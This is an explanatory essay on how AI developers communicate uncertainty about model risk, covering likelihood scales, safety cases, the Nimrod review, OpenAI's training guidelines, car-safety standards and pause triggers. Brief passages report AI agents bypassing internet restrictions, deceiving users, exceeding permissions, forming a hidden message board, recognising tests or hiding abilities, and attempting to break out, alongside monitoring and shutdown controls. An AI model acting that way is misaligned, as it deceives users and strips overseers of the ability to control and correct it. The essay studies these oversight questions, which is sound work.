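| Virtually certain, or almost certain | 99–100% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not, or roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
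| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely, or almost no chance | 0–1% | 1–5% |

Intelligence analysts call an event with a 60 per cent chance "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". The analysts' list of probability terms has no phrase for chances below 1 per cent, although a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe would matter a great deal.

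Directive 203 forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, because readers may confuse the two. IPCC authors often combine them, and even experts then mix them up. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine De Bruin and colleagues surveyed people who had written for the IPCC. They gave the same likelihood phrase a wider range of probabilities when it came with "medium confidence" than with "high confidence". *Confident, Likely, or Both?* notes that the IPCC has not updated its rules since 2010, despite complaints that authors applied them inconsistently. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* adds that "high confidence" at the end of a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that".

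Separate scales for likelihood and confidence would still be better than the single ratings that AI developers tend to publish. When Anthropic raised its misalignment rating to "low", for example, two scales would have shown whether it thought harm had become more likely, had lost confidence in its estimate, or both.

Neither scale can be used to rate a danger that nobody has identified, because a rating has to be attached to a finding. An author can still attach "low confidence" to the finding that a model is safe, so that readers at least know to expect surprises.

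### How readers understand the words

In 2009 David Budescu, Stephen Broomell and Han-Hui Por gave volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability phrases such as "very unlikely" conveyed. Their answers were generally closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended, even when they could consult the official scale. The answers also varied a lot between people, partly with their views on climate change. Budescu and colleagues later found the same pattern in 24 countries. Readers interpreted the phrases more accurately when the number appeared alongside, as in "very unlikely (less than 10 per cent)".

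Readers who take a probability phrase to mean something closer to 50 per cent than the developer intended will overestimate a danger described as "very unlikely" and put too little trust in a safeguard described as "virtually certain" to work. Developers can reduce both mistakes by printing the intended number beside the phrase every time they use it, instead of once in an appendix.

Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) found that when people were told how uncertain a figure was, they noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly. This is relevant to companies, which may fear losing trust if they admit doubt. The five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, showed 5,780 people facts about subjects such as global warming and immigration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Trust fell mostly when the uncertainty was expressed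 in words, such as that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. A numerical range reduced trust less.

The readers in those experiments were judging a figure with a margin of error, and they had nothing at stake. The experiments did not test how customers react when a developer admits that its list of dangers is probably incomplete, and they might react differently.

### The safety case

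A decision to release a model depends on many findings. Engineers show how such findings fit together in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic published sketches of such arguments for future models. It said that a mathematical guarantee of safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and that a safety case should ideally conclude with a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

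A safety case for the coding model might run as follows:

- Claim: no customer will lose more than an hour's work because of the model.
- Argument: the model can delete files only in the customer's working folder. A separate program copies that folder every hour to storage that the model cannot reach, so the customer can restore anything older than an hour.
- Evidence: the access settings, the records of 1,000 trial restorations, and a report by a red team that tried to reach the storage and failed.

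The argument is the easiest part to leave out. Without it, an executive would see 1,000 successful restorations and have to work out for herself why they are relevant to the claim.

The computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed a version of the safety case called Assurance 2.0, in which the writers must also record reasons why the case might be wrong, called defeaters. The writers can answer a defeater with more evidence, or change the system or the claim to avoid it. If they can do neither, they leave it in the document as a residual doubt and explain why they think the remaining risk is acceptable.

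| Defeater | Response | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The copying program may stop without anyone noticing. | The team adds an alarm and stops the program 50 times to test it. | Little |
| Two customers may share a cloud account that gives the model a way into the storage. | The team limits the claim to customers with their own accounts. | No claim about shared accounts |
| The model may damage a file that nobody opens until the good copies have expired. | The team keeps copies for a year instead of a month. | Files that customers open less than once a year |
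| The model may reach the storage by a route that nobody has thought of. | The red team searched for three weeks. | An unknown number of routes |

The last row is a catch-all. It gives the executive no probability, but she can see how long people looked and ask what would happen if such a route existed. In ordinary engineering practice, according to Feakins and colleagues, a named "risk owner" must then decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. A written record also preserves doubts that people might leave out when summarising for their superiors, provided the superiors read it.

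### When a safety case becomes paperwork

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan just after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The Ministry of Defence had a safety case for the Nimrod, drawn up between 2001 and 2005 with help from the manufacturer, BAE Systems. The safety case should have identified this danger.

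The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, called that safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in 2009. BAE Systems had handed it over without making clear to the ministry that more than 40 per cent of the hazards were still marked "open" and more than 30 per cent "unclassified". According to Haddon-Cave, everyone involved had assumed that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as a way of documenting what they already believed. He proposed calling such documents "risk cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger rather than for proof of safety. British defence authorities later considered and rejected the idea.

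Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, fear that AI developers will repeat the mistake. They argue that existing proposals mostly try to justify a release after the model is finished, by showing that testers found no problems. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, they write, not because test aircraft failed to crash. A developer should therefore start the safety case before training and keep revising it until it retires the model. They also found a proposed safety case that went straight from test results to the claim that a model posed no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument connecting the two.

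Their own example also has a gap. Its main claim is that a frontier model will not have a catastrophic impact, and they support this by showing how a developer would control two hazards: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its makers' aims. The conclusion follows only if there are no other routes to catastrophe, and the example includes no argument for that. They meant it as an illustration, and a real case would list more hazards, but a longer list would not by itself show that no hazard was missing. A team using Assurance 2.0 would at least have to record "there may be a third hazard" as a defeater.

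Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has a more basic objection. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that writing safety cases has bad "epistemic effects" on developers, and that they should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Someone assigned to argue that a model is safe has a reason to stop looking for evidence of risk once the argument sounds convincing. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting that evidence throughout development, but the Nimrod case shows that a safety case can also discourage people from looking for it.

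### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because each new level of ability brings new complexity.

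The most promising part of OpenAI's training safety guidelines is a required dissent. According to the Chinese journalist Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone who did not write the safety case must look for holes in it and estimate the risk separately. The team that wants to train the model must respond to the dissent. The document then goes to senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the training run. If the two risk estimates differ by a factor of ten, the leaders can see a disagreement that a single agreed figure would have hidden. Feynman had to interview NASA's engineers and managers separately to discover such a disagreement.

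The developer must have a plan ready for pausing every affected run if somebody finds a flaw that may invalidate the case, such as a new security hole. OpenAI also wants to track whether models recognise that they are being tested. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI would set thresholds at which such recognition blocks further work.

These guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz thinks following them all would be a great improvement but would still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about what he calls the enumeration pattern, in which a developer lists risks and deals with each one as if the list were complete. He would also count a model's attempt to break out as an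 incident even if a safeguard stopped it.

OpenAI had introduced safety cases by 18 November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). On 16 November it had signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people at OpenAI for four months and has promised to list in its reports the questions it could not assess. OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be redacted, but it cannot ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

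A frank document may still have no effect on the people who read it. David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including the system card for GPT-6 Astra, and resigned in the autumn because he thought the AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. He wrote that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Mowshowitz considers the Astra card deeply alarming to anyone prepared to take it in. If Mowshowitz is right, the decision-makers released the model after Robinson had told them in print what was wrong.

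### How car makers argue about unknown dangers

ISO 21448, an engineering standard for cars, has a separate category for dangers that nobody has described. The International Organization for Standardization published the full version in 2022. It covers harm that driving systems cause when no part is broken. For example, a car might brake hard on a motorway because its camera system misidentifies a life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van as a real cyclist.

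The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known | Keep it that way | Test each scenario and improve the system |
| Unknown | No action needed | Search for scenarios, and argue that few remain |

Engineers start by listing known hazardous scenarios and changing the design, or restricting where the system may drive, until each is acceptably safe. They then look for unknown hazardous scenarios through long drives on public roads, randomised simulations and reports from cars already in use. Before release, the manufacturer must argue that the risk from hazardous scenarios not yet found is acceptably small.

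A manufacturer can limit the risk from unknown scenarios without describing them, because a test driver can recognise a dangerous event without knowing its cause. If the target is at most one unjustified emergency stop per million kilometres, the rule of three requires three million kilometres of driving without one. That result puts an upper bound on the total rate of such stops from all causes, including photographs on vans and causes nobody has imagined, as long as the test roads resemble the roads customers use. After a software change, the manufacturer may have to drive much of the distance again.

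A developer could use this method for the coding model. A program that compared each customer's files before and after every run and flagged any unexplained loss would detect the damage when two copies undid each other's work, even though nobody had foreseen that problem. But the method depends on harm being easy to recognise, and a subtly wrong medical answer leaves no obvious sign. A car maker can also state in advance which roads, speeds and weather its system is for. The developer of a general-purpose model has no such list, so it can't define a representative sample of use equivalent to three million kilometres of driving.

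### What developers say they cannot rule out

AI developers already publish many of their doubts, but they do so in different documents and in different terms.

| Statement in 2026 | What it leaves open | What would help to settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI on Astra, August | Whether the model had reached the "Critical" level in hacking | Harder tests |
| Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5, September | Whether a critical-severity jailbreak exists that testers did not find | A longer search, though it could never settle it fully |
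| Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2, November | Whether poor scores in a biology exercise reflected the model or its faulty tools | The same exercise with working tools |
| Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report | Whether models notice tests more often than researchers believe, or hide abilities | A way to detect this without relying on what models write |
| OpenAI on training, November | Whether a model's alignment will prevent harm during training | No method yet |

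The doubt in the Risk Report affects most of the other doubts, because it weakens the evidence from any poor score in hacking or biology. Someone who reads only one model's system card may not connect that doubt to the scores.

A decision-maker can also learn more from some of these statements than from others. OpenAI's sentence about Astra specifies an ability and a level, so she can look up what the company has promised to do at that level. If she reads "We found no critical jailbreak", she still has to find out elsewhere how hard anyone tried to find one.

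Take an invented sentence of the least helpful kind: "We tested the coding model thoroughly and found no failures." The developer could write this instead:

> We ran the coding model once on each of 1,000 machines, chosen at random from those whose owners had agreed to take part. We found no case of it deleting a file the owner wanted. Our checker detects about nine in ten such deletions, so at 95 per cent confidence the true rate could be as high as 0.33 per cent, or 33,000 deletions in ten million uses. Each run lasted less than an hour and used one copy of the model on one machine. Nobody tried to make the model misbehave. Our head of customer support thinks the true rate may be higher, because owners of old, crowded machines rarely agreed to take part. She would spend another month testing on such machines.

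The 33,000 comes from dividing the rule of three's limit, 3/1,000, by the checker's success rate of 0.9, which gives about 0.0033. An executive can weigh the 33,000 against the cost of a deletion. She can also see why a colleague disagrees and what it would cost to find out who is right.

The sentence about one copy on one machine is the most useful for finding unknown unknowns. A developer that has never thought about two copies interacting cannot list that as untested. But it can describe exactly how it ran the tests, and a customer who plans to run six copies on one server will notice the difference.

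The new version is about ten times as long as the old one, and a minister who received fifty like it might not read any. Somebody therefore has to choose which doubts go on the first page, and the others may again be overlooked. One reasonable rule is to start with the doubts that would change the decision if they proved justified.

### Making doubt trigger action

Decision-makers can also agree beforehand that a particular doubt will lead to a particular action, so that nobody has to argue for the action at the last minute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. In July 2025 it rated ChatGPT agent "High" for biological and chemical risk without definite proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, and it did the same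 with GPT-5 the next month. The rating brought stronger safeguards. OpenAI also treats the result of a single attempt to bring out a model's abilities as the minimum the model can do.

The same principle had larger effects in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded it could not rule out that Astra had reached "Critical", the level above High, in cybersecurity. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI applied its strictest security to all work with Astra, and a significant number of tasks had to wait until they met the new standard. Partly because of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and put its largest planned run on hold.

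OpenAI's new rule for alerts may matter more in the long run. If its monitors report that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This reverses the burden of proof that staff applied in June, when they found the agents' message board and let the evaluation continue because they had no proof that it was serious. The Chinese technology site ITHome reports that a central control can now stop the models' output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used by the work it monitors.

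After an agent in training bypassed its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome. Later that month it dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra. That decision is weaker evidence than the pause that OpenAI acts on doubt, because testers had seen the model deceive users and exceed its permissions, so the company was responding to known faults.

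A staged release is a milder response to the same kind of doubt. The developer can decide in advance which reports from the first users would lead it to stop the release.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, turns some of this into written commitments. Developers can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to define levels of risk they would not accept and to leave a safety margin below them. The margin must allow for the model's abilities improving after the assessment, tests missing some of what it can do, and people getting round its safeguards. Developers should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. A developer whose models have often surprised it should therefore leave a wider margin, though the code does not specify how wide.

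Signatories also agree to carry out open-ended testing, in which testers look for unexpected behaviour instead of checking a list. OpenAI made a similar promise in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which listed "seeking out unknown-unknowns" among its five main elements. Its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet legal requirements, defines risk more narrowly, including only severe harms that are "foreseeable and material". Under the same framework, OpenAI records why it considers a model's risks acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would fail. A regulator could use this record to ask whether any of those conditions had occurred.

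### Who decides when the doubt is over?

All these triggers leave the developer to decide how hard to test, whether a result counts as ruling something out, and when it has learned enough to continue. A developer under pressure could describe evidence that "cannot rule out the Critical level" as showing "no sign of the Critical level", and both descriptions could be true.

The decision to restart is the weakest point. In August OpenAI said its largest run would stay on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment", but didn't say how much would be enough. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) noted that the company had given no restart date. The run restarted ten days later, on 28 August. OpenAI may have had good reasons, but outsiders had no standard for checking them.

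A post on the Alignment Forum, *openai has already ended an internal pause*, finds the same gap across the industry. Developers promise to end a pause once they have reduced a risk to "an acceptable level", which the post calls a tautology. It makes an exception for protecting model weights from theft, where companies can use a scale of five security levels from the research organisation RAND. It also cites a proposal by Alaga and Schuett to set two thresholds, so that a developer needs stronger evidence to restart than it needed to stop. This would prevent a company from restarting as soon as a warning sign disappeared, but it does not specify what evidence would be adequate for each danger.

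A developer can also rewrite the trigger. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. The argument is serious, because a pause by one company does not remove the danger from the others' models. But the new condition is unrelated to how much anyone knows about the model. Anthropic could now pause over a doubt about a system one month and continue despite the same doubt the next, depending on how well a rival was doing.
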